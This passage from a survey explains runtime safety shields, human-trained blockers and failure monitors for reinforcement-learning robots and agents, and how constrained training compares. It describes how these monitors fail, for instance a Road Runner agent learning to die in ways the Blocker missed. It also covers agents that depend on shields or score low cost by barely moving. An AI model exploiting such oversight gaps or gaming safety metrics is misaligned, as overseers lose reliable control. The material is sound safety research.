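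The controller chooses an action only at intervals, but the inequality has to hold continuously. At 2 metres per second, a robot that makes 50 decisions per second travels 4 centimetres between decisions, so the designer has to add a margin. Finding *h* is harder. The braking formula works for a robot in a corridor, but a walking robot can fall in many ways and has no such simple formula. For robot arms, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) observes that engineers often rely on the particular robot's geometry and on braking manoeuvres instead of applying such general methods directly.

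A barrier can also keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job, as the collision rules did for the navigation robot. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. Its policy was built only for walking towards the far side, and a shield corrects its actions. In simulation, a shield that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A shield that also required it to reach the other side often got it across, but the robot could fall as it landed. The most successful shield required the robot to cross, land safely and stay safe afterwards, and the real robot also made the jump with this shield.

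### The cost of checking every action

A shield has to finish its check before the robot's next action is due. Thumm and Althoff's check takes an average of 0.5 milliseconds out of the 4 available. Solving a formula with many rules can take longer and less predictable amounts of time. Kim and colleagues therefore give their optimiser a time limit, after which the shield uses the solver to find a safe action. They regard the computation needed for real-time use as an open problem. *CBF-RL* (2025) also notes that solving an optimisation problem at every step can require a lot of computation. It trains a humanoid robot with a barrier function so that the robot can climb stairs without the shield afterwards. This removes the shield's computation at runtime, but the robot's safety then depends on what the network has learned.

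In the navigation experiments of Corsi and colleagues, the shield had to run at every step, although it overrode fewer than 9% of the policy's actions. To avoid unnecessary checks, they take their verified map of the input regions where the policy might break the safety rules and merge these regions into a compact description before deployment. At runtime, the shield runs only if a quick lookup finds that the current input is in one of these regions. Outside them, the shield would have approved the policy's action anyway, so skipping it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

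The shield must still check every action it would override, so if it overrides 9% of actions, verification can remove at most 91% of the checks. The proportion of time saved is smaller, because the shield also checks many safe actions in the marked regions, and the lookup takes time. Suppose a check takes 10 milliseconds, a lookup takes 0.1, and the robot spends a fifth of its time in marked regions. The shield's average time per step falls from 10 milliseconds to 2.1, a reduction of 79%.

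In a marked region, however, the robot now needs 10.1 milliseconds, slightly more than before. The method saves energy and frees the processor for other work, but the robot still needs a computer fast enough to run the full check before its next action. If engineers retrain the policy, they also have to verify the new network before they can safely switch the shield off anywhere.

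## Can a shield be built without a reliable model of the environment?

A designer needs to know how far the braking robot moves at each speed to shield it, and how fast people can reach the robot arm to shield that. For many tasks, nobody can write down such a safety model. Researchers have tried relying instead on a list of possible events without their probabilities, a simulator, a human overseer, a record of past accidents, or signals from inside the policy's own network. Weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees, and the methods that assume the least can only make failures less frequent.

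### A robot that doesn't know where it is

Absolute shields don't need probabilities, but earlier ones had to know the current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that doesn't need to know the state either. It tracks the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in. After each action, the shield computes where the agent could now be and removes the states that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whichever of these states the agent is in and whatever it observes next.

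Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a dark corridor with a stairwell at cell 7. Each move takes it forward one or two cells, and it can't tell which, but it can always stand still. After one move it is in cell 2 or 3, and after two moves it is in cell 3, 4 or 5. From cell 5, a third move could end in the stairwell, so the shield forbids it, even if the robot is really in cell 3. Now suppose a lamp in cell 4 is visible only from that cell. If the robot sees the lamp after two moves, the belief support shrinks to cell 4, and the shield allows another move, which ends in cell 5 or 6. If it doesn't see the lamp, it must be in cell 3 or 5, and the shield still forbids a third move.

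The model can also be inexact if the rule only forbids certain states. It may then include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. If the agent must also be able to reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact, because a transition that never happens could make the goal look reachable from a state where it isn't.

A system with *n* states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, so the calculation can become very hard. But Carr and colleagues used a logic solver to compute each of their shields within a few minutes, including one for a grid world with 4,232 states.

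The shields were tested in six grid worlds. Over 5,000 episodes, unshielded agents broke the safety rule an average of 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while shielded agents never broke it. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input didn't make it safe, because it still had to try dangerous actions to learn that they were dangerous.

The shield's effect on task performance varied. In one world, the agent has to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. An agent choosing moves at random hit a trap after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it, so even an untrained agent got useful experience. In another world, where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, the shield hardly changed the reward. It seldom blocked a move, and the collisions it prevented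 were very unlikely. When it did block one, the agent usually had an equally good alternative or could scan the grid to locate the other robot.

If the specification allows some risk, the shield also needs probabilities, or confidence intervals for them. Sometimes experts know the equations of motion but not the value of every parameter. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let experts write a shield with unknown parameters, which the shield estimates at runtime. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic.

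### Looking ahead in a simulator

Old Atari games run on modern computers in an emulator, a program that reproduces the original console. The rules of each game are embedded in its code, and nobody has a usable model of them. But a program can save a position in the emulator, try some moves and return to the saved position.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used this to test and shield some of the best agents then available. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games. Some are general, such as never losing a life, and others apply to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. A program detects violations from the life counter, the score or the colours of pixels on the screen. The researchers ran each agent from 30 slightly different starting positions and counted a property as satisfied only if the agent never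 violated it. Of the 42 properties, 24 were violated by every agent and only four were satisfied by all of them. Several of the violated properties are easy for a person to satisfy. For example, a player can keep the gun from overheating just by not shooting for a moment.

Before each action, the shield runs the emulator forward for a fixed number of steps. It blocks any action that can't be followed by a safe sequence of that length, and picks the action the policy ranks highest among the rest. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) sequences of five steps, and about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. The shield avoids checking most of them by trying the policy's choices first and searching for alternatives only if those lead to a violation.

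Giacobbe and colleagues tested a shield with a five-step horizon on two agents. It eliminated all violations of the "shallow" properties, for which the fatal mistake comes at most ten frames before the violation. It also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied from most starting positions. But one agent still violated 26 properties from every starting position, and the other violated 21. In Bowling, one property requires the player to hit at least one pin. A bad throw happens hundreds of frames before the ball passes the pins. By the time the shield can detect the miss, no action can prevent it, so the shield leaves the policy's choice unchanged.

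The shielded agents scored only slightly higher than before. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that this is why training hadn't removed the violations.

A shield that checks actions in a simulator must look far enough ahead to see the violation a bad action leads to. Suppose the braking robot is ten cells from the wall on the dry floor, at speed 4, and proposes to hold its speed. That would take it to six cells from the wall, where a crash is certain but still three steps away. A shield with a horizon of three steps would allow the move, and one with a horizon of four would block it. Four steps are enough everywhere in that corridor, because no dangerous state is more than three steps from a crash. In general, a shield of this kind is as safe as an absolute shield if its horizon covers the longest possible delay between a mistake and the violation. But to know that delay, the designer needs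 the sort of knowledge about the environment that the simulator was meant to replace.

The Atari emulator also has the advantage of making exact predictions, because it is the game itself. A robot's simulator, or a world model learned from data, only approximates the environment, and the shield inherits its errors.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

People can recognise many dangers that they couldn't describe in a formula. Saunders and colleagues slowed down three Atari games so that a person could watch every frame for about four hours and replace catastrophic actions with safe ones. They then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the games at full speed. They made it block any action that seemed even slightly likely to be catastrophic, because a false alarm does far less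 harm than a missed catastrophe.

The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it hadn't been trained on, including one that had been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Road Runner was harder because the agent can lose a life on the first level in more varied ways. The first Blocker failed once the agent discovered the unguarded corner of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. If the deaths were real catastrophes, however,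 one every 10,000 frames would still be unacceptable.

A learning agent is hard for a Blocker to contain. It tries many actions at random, and in Road Runner a well-timed death earns extra points. Whenever the agent found a way of dying that the Blocker missed, training made the agent more likely to repeat it. The effect was similar to that of the adversaries trained against KataGo, although nobody designed the agent to attack the Blocker.

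A person could also prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would need to play well to recognise that error, so human oversight has a limited horizon too.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. The figure is this low only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.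 For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, they estimate at least a year.

Human oversight therefore takes the most human time when failures are rare. Calling the person only when the agent approaches an unfamiliar situation could reduce that time, but the program that triggers the calls must then never miss a dangerous situation, which is the original problem.

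### Learning from accidents

Without a model, a simulator or an overseer, a shield can still learn from what goes wrong. The simplest version is a table. Shperberg, Liu and Stone record each action that turns out to be catastrophic and the state in which the agent took it. Their shield then blocks that action in that state, which guarantees that the agent never makes the same mistake twice. If several agents share the table, none repeats a mistake that another has made. In a test, ten agents found the best policy about ten times as fast when they shared a table as when they kept separate ones.

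The guarantee depends on three assumptions that Shperberg, Liu and Stone call strong. The environment must be discrete, since a robot with continuous sensors almost never encounters exactly the same state twice. The table must fit in memory. And the agent must be told which action was the mistake, although the action that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier. The researchers suggest that experts could identify the mistake afterwards, as accident investigators do in aviation.

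Even if all three hold, the agent adds each entry to the table only after an accident. The test environment is a grid in which lava appears on random tiles. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but there are some 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the experiment treats each as a separate kind of event. The agent with the table was the only one to learn the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. But the table gives little protection against the many rare mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

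A shield has to generalise to block a mistake that hasn't been made before. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that builds a small automaton from the agent's experience during training. The algorithm merges situations that have led to the same results over a long enough sequence of actions. If an action was harmful in one of them, the shield blocks it in the others too. A standard version merges situations unless it has evidence that they differ, which made the shield block so many harmless actions that the agent couldn't explore. Waga and colleagues therefore require evidence of similarity before merging, and let the agent try any action the automaton has no information about. This reduced the number of accidents in training, but an untried action can still be catastrophic.

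Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, apply the idea to robots with continuous states and actions. Their shield, ADVICE, works as follows:

1. The agent trains without protection for 500 to 1,000 episodes. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a collision, and safe if it completed part of the task or was the first of an episode. It ignores all the others.
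2. A network learns to represent each combination of state and action as a point, with safe ones close together and far from unsafe ones.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest known points. By default, at least four of them must be safe. The requirement becomes stricter if collisions have recently become more frequent.
4. If the action fails this test, ADVICE tries a range of alternatives and takes the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, it lets the original action through.

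In simulated navigation tasks, ADVICE roughly halved violations compared with earlier methods. The main plots start at episode 1,000, so they leave out the collisions that the agent needed to have first. Learning from collisions is acceptable in a simulator, or with a cheap robot in a padded room, but not where a single collision could kill somebody. Another weakness is that ADVICE stops intervening when every option looks dangerous. A fallback controller that brakes would be a better last resort wherever braking is possible.

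Other learned shields estimate risk with a critic, a network that predicts the long-term consequences of an action. *ProSh* (2025) proves that its shield is safe during training, with a guarantee that depends only on the critic's accuracy. However, the theory covers mainly deterministic environments, and a critic is least accurate early in training, when the agent explores most. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts with a shield that looks only one or a few steps ahead. It uses the shield's one-step risk estimates to train a critic that predicts whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. Training became considerably safer in simulated navigation tasks. The critic lets the shield account for risks further ahead, but it replaces an exact search with a prediction that may be wrong.

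### Failure alarms for robots that follow instructions

Some newer robot policies, called vision-language-action policies, take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the black bowl on the plate" and output arm movements. They learn largely from human demonstrations. Nobody has a safety model for everything they might be asked to do, so researchers have tried to predict failures from the policies' internal activity.

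SAFE, a detector from 2025, is a small network that reads this activity at every step and outputs a score for the risk that the attempt will eventually fail. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer records the scores of successful attempts and chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms. If that rate is 10%, about 90% of the successful attempts must stay below the threshold from start to finish. This method, a form of conformal prediction, limits false alarms on new successful attempts if they come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, but it does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

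If the lighting changes and all the scores drop, a failing attempt that would have crossed the threshold may stay below it. If the scores rise instead, the detector stops attempts that were going well. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SAFECAST* with new objects, clutter, different lighting and other changes. They then added attempts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used for training and calibration. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures detected, so a perfect detector scores 1. π₀, π₀-FAST and OpenVLA are the robot policies.

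| Detector | Simulated, π₀ | Simulated, OpenVLA | Real robot, π₀ | Real robot, π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, SAFE scored lower than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule scored well because more than half of the attempts failed, but it is useless in practice because the robot would never get to work. The result still shows how badly a calibrated detector can perform once conditions change. The extra data helped in all four settings, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that other kinds of change may still make the detector fail.

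The timing of the alarm also matters. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces some early and late alarms to the training data. SAFE learns from attempts labelled only as successes or failures, so it treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the early steps when the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues instead mark when the robot first goes wrong. To save labour, they first train the detector on warning signs in the robot's movements, such as freezing or jerking, then ask people to label only the attempts where its predictions are most uncertain. This improved both failure detection and the timing of the alarms.

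Stopping a robot whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar would be wasteful, because it may still succeed. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran 1,400 simulated attempts under changed conditions, and the robot succeeded in 751 of them. Their method first checks whether the starting situation is unfamiliar and, if so, estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and internal activity. After 60 actions, it gave a randomly chosen failing attempt a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one about 85% of the time. But the first check missed 15% of the changed situations, including 39% of those in which objects had moved, and the full system gives no risk score in those cases. The check also runs only at the start, so it can't detect later changes.

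In these studies, failure mostly means that the robot didn't complete its task, so a robot that puts the bowl on the plate but knocks over a kettle on the way counts as a success. A designer who wants to prevent accidents like this has to define them and collect examples. The alarm also needs a fallback controller that can respond to it, and simply stopping is unsafe if the robot is holding something over a person's head.

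## What does a shield do to learning?

Engineers can add a shield to a trained policy, or they can train the policy with the shield in place. The two approaches are equally safe if the shield is correct, because its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. But the resulting robots can differ in how well they do their jobs and in what happens if someone later switches the shield off.

### A shield the policy never trained with

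A policy trained without a shield hasn't learned what happens when a shield replaces its actions. Near a limit, the robot may start chattering, moving jerkily without making progress as the policy keeps steering it towards the limit and the shield keeps steering it back. Kim and colleagues' navigation robot similarly moved back and forth in front of obstacles.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small real drone along a set path. When they added the shield only after training, the drone followed the path poorly. A policy trained with the shield and penalized for each correction flew more smoothly and followed the path better. The first policy had trained without any penalty for crossing the limits, though, so its training gave it no incentive to stay within them.

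In a more direct comparison in simulation, *FAITH* (2026) reports that the policy earned less reward when it didn't train through the shield, because it hadn't adapted to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly. The shield was itself learned from data, and the policy's many unsafe proposals may have made it harder to learn a good shield.

### Why a fixed shield doesn't prevent convergence

Suppose the braking robot is on the dry floor at (4, 3), four cells from the wall at speed 3. The policy proposes to accelerate, and the shield always substitutes braking, which takes the robot to (2, 2). If the agent records its own proposal, it finds that "accelerate" at (4, 3) leads to (2, 2). This is odd but consistent, so the agent can learn it like any other fact about its environment. If φ(*s*, *a*) is the action the shield executes when the agent proposes *a* in state *s*, the agent faces a new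 MDP with

P_φ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = P(*s*′ | *s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) and r_φ(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)).

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, on two conditions. First, the rule for choosing replacement actions must not change over time, though it may be random with constant probabilities. Second, the agent must observe the shield's internal state if that state affects which actions the shield blocks. The water tank's shield, for example, tracks how long the valve has kept its setting. An agent that observed only the water level could not tell why closing the valve sometimes worked and sometimes didn't.

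An algorithm could still converge to a poor policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that with a perfectly permissive shield, which leaves every safe action unchanged, the best shielded policy earns as much as the best policy that never breaks the rule. Every safe policy is still available and earns what it did before. Whatever the agent proposes, the actions the shield lets through form a safe policy, so they can't earn more than the best safe policy does.

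The theorem assumes that every episode starts in a safe state and that the same shield stays on in deployment. It doesn't cover a shield that also blocks safe actions, such as Kim and colleagues' rule against all right turns close to an obstacle, because the best policy might need one of those turns. It describes only the limit of training, not how long training takes. It also preserves an algorithm's convergence guarantee only if the algorithm already has one, and algorithms that use deep neural networks usually don't.

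If the shield changes during training, the MDP changes with it. For example, a shield that estimates the risk of slipping from data may block holding speed at (8, 3) at first and allow it once it has more samples. What the agent has learned about "hold" is then out of date, and may stay so if the agent has stopped proposing that action. The shield also affects the data it gets, since it learns little about actions it blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this setting "particularly challenging" and describes trade-offs between safety and exploration.

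According to Koenighofer and colleagues, one advantage of a probabilistic shield is that it can relax its threshold as the agent improves and tighten it when the agent approaches unsafe regions. The convergence argument doesn't apply while the threshold is changing, but it applies again once the shield stops changing, as long as the agent is still exploring enough to correct what it learned earlier.

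### When shields speed up learning

In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a delivery drone has to avoid buildings and a second drone, which the shield treats as hostile. Over about 100,000 training steps, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule more than 1,000 times on average, while the shielded agent never did. Both ended with similar rewards, but the shielded agent reached them in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

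In the demonstration with wind, shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 also sped up learning. The agent received more reward with them than with a threshold of zero, which forced a long detour, or with no shield, which led to more crashes.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports similar results from two other grid worlds. On slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In a world with a patrolling adversary, the unshielded agent never learned to reliably avoid capture, while the shielded one soon reached the goal.

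How much a shield speeds up learning depends on how much of the learning would otherwise go into avoiding danger. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks. In one, it had to circle as fast as possible inside a square wall, and a shield that simulated each action in advance made training much faster. In the other, it had to reach a goal past four pillars, and the same shield made less difference because the direct route was often safe. The car never broke the safety rule in either task. In Alshiekh and colleagues' test on Seaquest, the shield didn't change the learning speed.

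A shield can also slow learning. Koenighofer and colleagues note that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from finding the best policy.

Some published comparisons also unfairly favour the safer method. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning. They found that some had given only the safe agents easier starting conditions, or had tuned only the safe method's settings. When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend starting training episodes only in states from which the shield can find a safe plan. This is sensible, but a fair comparison would have to start the unshielded agent in the same states.

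### Which action should the agent learn from?

When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent can record what happened in several ways. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and the shield again replaces "accelerate" with "brake" at (4, 3).

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerate | −1 |
| Executed action | Brake | −1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 2 | Accelerate | −3 |

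The first method matches the MDP used in the convergence argument. The agent learns that proposing to accelerate is exactly as good as braking, so training does not discourage it from proposing to accelerate.

With the second method, the agent learns the true effect of braking but nothing about accelerating. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for critics. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that on-policy algorithms, such as PPO, must record the proposed action. These algorithms learn from actions sampled from their own current policy, and the shield's replacement isn't sampled from it. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC, can also learn from other actions, so they can use either method.

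Hamilton and colleagues' results support this distinction. In one task, agents had to keep a pendulum upright for 200 steps. PPO agents that recorded proposed actions earned an average return of 988 out of 1,000. Those that recorded executed actions earned 851 with the shield on, but lost control after an average of 65 steps without it. SAC agents did equally well with both methods.

The third method discourages unsafe proposals, but the penalty can distort what the agent learns. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the only agent to find the best path was one that submitted a ranking of three actions and paid no penalty for corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

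reward − α‖proposed action − executed action‖².

If a robot proposes to drive at 1 metre per second and the shield allows 0.5, the penalty is 0.25α. If it proposes 0.6, the penalty is only 0.01α, so training rewards the agent for getting closer to a safe action. In theory, this penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the agent could propose the shield's action and get the same result without a penalty. In practice, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of α affects the behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the trained policy will propose only safe actions.

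A pre-shield avoids the problem of whom to credit, since the agent chooses from the safe actions in the first place.

### Fewer emergency stops

Sometimes the agent can't copy the shield's action. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) used a shield like the one on Thumm and Althoff's robot arm, which can brake the robot hard partway through an action. These stops are safe but take time, wear out the hardware and are uncomfortable for people nearby. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach the correct button among moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 per stop made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided triggering the shield above all else and performed badly at its task.

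Thumm and colleagues instead check the whole action, plus a stop at the end, before the robot begins it. If the action might trigger an emergency stop, their program looks for another in one of two ways. "Proactive replacement" tries random actions until one passes the check. "Proactive projection" looks for a reachable position close to the policy's target. If the program finds no replacement, the robot takes a neutral action, such as standing still. The original shield keeps running, so the guarantee doesn't change.

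They tested this on a simulated robot arm working near a person. With the ordinary shield, the trained agent triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps. Both new methods cut this to about 0.25%. Replacement didn't lower performance, and projection lowered it only slightly. In the driving tasks, projection was much more effective, because random sampling often failed to find an acceptable action. The emergency-stop figures don't include how often the program changed the policy's action beforehand, so they don't show that the policy itself had become safer.

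### Does the policy come to depend on the shield?

At (4, 3), the shielded robot brakes whether the policy proposes to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. If the agent records its proposals without a penalty, all three have the same value, so training does not favour braking. A pre-shield can have the same effect. The agent never tries the blocked actions at (4, 3), so its network scores them by generalising from other states. Accelerating is safe in most of the corridor, so it may get the highest score here too. If it does, the robot will drive into the wall when someone removes the shield.

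Hamilton and colleagues looked for such dependence in 880 agents. Their title uses "run time assurance", an aerospace engineering term for shields and similar safeguards. Besides the pendulum, the tasks included docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit that fell as it approached. After training, each agent performed its task 100 times with the shield and 100 times without. The table gives docking success rates for PPO agents whose shield simulated a fallback controller before allowing each action.

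| Task | Penalty for interventions | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the pendulum task, the same kind of agent succeeded every time with or without the shield. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the shield. Even agents with identical settings differed, depending on the random numbers used in training. Penalizing agents when the shield intervened made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out.

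Agents can also depend on a shield even when their success rate barely drops without it. Another shield used a formula for the safe region instead of a simulation. Agents trained with it but without a penalty docked in 85% of 2D episodes with the shield on and 83% with it off. But with the shield off, they broke the speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Agents trained with the same shield and a penalty broke it 1.2 times per episode and docked in 89% of episodes.

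A third group trained without a shield but with a penalty for breaking the rules. These agents broke the limit 1.1 times per episode and docked in 68% of episodes. In this task, then, the safe behaviour that remained after training came almost entirely from the penalty. The shield kept the agents safe while they learned and may have helped them learn to dock.

How the shield intervenes also matters. Some shields wait until the last moment and then switch to a fallback controller, while others make the smallest possible correction. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents generally ended up performing better with the first kind, and they suggest that late intervention lets the agent gather more varied experience. The smallest correction can still be the better choice in deployment, as it was for Kim and colleagues' robot without lidar.

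### Taking the shield away

Carr and colleagues studied two ways of removing a shield after initial training: switching it off at once, or applying it with a probability that gradually falls to zero. Switching it off at once can leave the agent too reliant on it. They report that with the gradual method, agents can learn to imitate the shield and keep the performance gains it gave them.

Gradually removing the shield gives the agent the experience it was missing. If the shield is active in 90% of steps, one unsafe proposal in ten goes through, and the agent experiences the result. This brings back some of the accidents the shield was meant to prevent, so it should be done in a simulator. It also helps only with mistakes the policy makes fairly often. If the policy proposes a particular fatal action once in 100,000 episodes, the shield will probably be gone before the agent has learned anything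 from that action.

Carr and colleagues report that their agents stay safe after the shield is removed, but the evidence is experimental. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the shielded action but not the policy, so the shield has to stay on in deployment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume it will, so they don't regard the policy's dependence on the shield as a problem.

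Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield mainly when it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety. Removing the shield can also make the agent easier to verify, because the analysis no longer has to include it.

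## How do shields compare with safer training?

Engineers can train a policy to propose fewer dangerous actions instead of correcting the actions it proposes. Most such methods work without a safety model, so they suit tasks for which nobody can build a shield.

### A limit on the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm separate from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, which might be 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

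maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ *d*,

where J_R is the expected total reward of an episode, J_C is its expected total cost, and *d* is a limit set by the designer. The designer no longer has to decide how much reward a collision is worth, only how much cost is acceptable on average.

The most common method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, and after each batch of episodes the program updates the weight:

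λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − *d*)).

Here Ĉ is the average cost of the episodes in the batch and η is a step size. With *d* = 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and an average of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The program therefore searches for the penalty weight that designers would otherwise find by trial and error.

The search is slow when the harm is rare. The delivery robot's short route leads to a fall once in 10,000 trips. If each fall counts as 1 unit of harm, λ must exceed 9,990 before the long route becomes the better choice, just as the hand-set penalty did. With 100 trips per batch and η = 100, each fall raises λ by about 1. If λ starts at zero, the robot has to fall about 10,000 times before it changes route. With a larger step size, the robot changes route after fewer falls, but each fall makes λ jump by a large amount.

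A limit on the average cost also does little to constrain single episodes. A policy with no cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 500 in each of the other five exactly meets a limit of 25. Whatever the limit, up to a quarter of all episodes can have a cost four times as high if the others have none.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, counted such episodes for PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that uses the multiplier. The limit on average cost was 25, and they called an episode catastrophic if its cost exceeded 100. In a driving simulator, 14% of episodes were catastrophic at the easy setting, 26% at the medium one and 32% at the hard one. In another simulator, where a car had to reach a goal among puddles and a moving box, 13% were. At the medium and hard settings, more than a quarter of episodes had costs above 100, so the average must have exceeded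 25 too. In these driving tasks the cost appears only when the car hits something, so the cost signal gives no warning of an approaching collision.

### How well do constrained agents do?

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots move around an arena or run forward. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the costs include touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the benchmark is designed around limits on expected total cost.

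A newer benchmark in the same style runs much faster, which allows larger comparisons. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs per combination. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost was below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe tasks out of 24 | Tasks with the highest safe reward |
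|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier more responsively | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Gives the agent its remaining budget as an input | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when costs exceed the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 20 | 6 |
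| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on almost every task but seldom earned a high reward. P3O earned the highest safe reward most often, but it exceeded the limit on seven tasks. These rankings also depend on settings unrelated to safety. In a task where the robot pushes a block, changing one ordinary PPO setting raised three methods' rewards from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS.

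The robots normally receive distance readings and measurements of their own movement. Tomilin and colleagues found that when the robots had to learn from camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward and still didn't reliably meet the limit.

Newer methods have lowered the average cost further, but costs still vary widely. On a Safety Gym navigation task, *SGPC* (2026) reports an average cost of 1.8 for its own method, with a spread of ±5.3. CVPO, a competing method, had a cost of 7.3 ± 11.7 and earned more reward. Cost can't be negative, so a spread larger than the average means that most results were near zero and a few were much higher.

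A low cost can also mean that the agent hardly moves. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated several methods on a racing track with seven goals, and no car reached the first goal in any of the 1,000 test episodes. The methods whose cars travelled furthest had the highest costs, so the low costs are poor evidence of safe driving.

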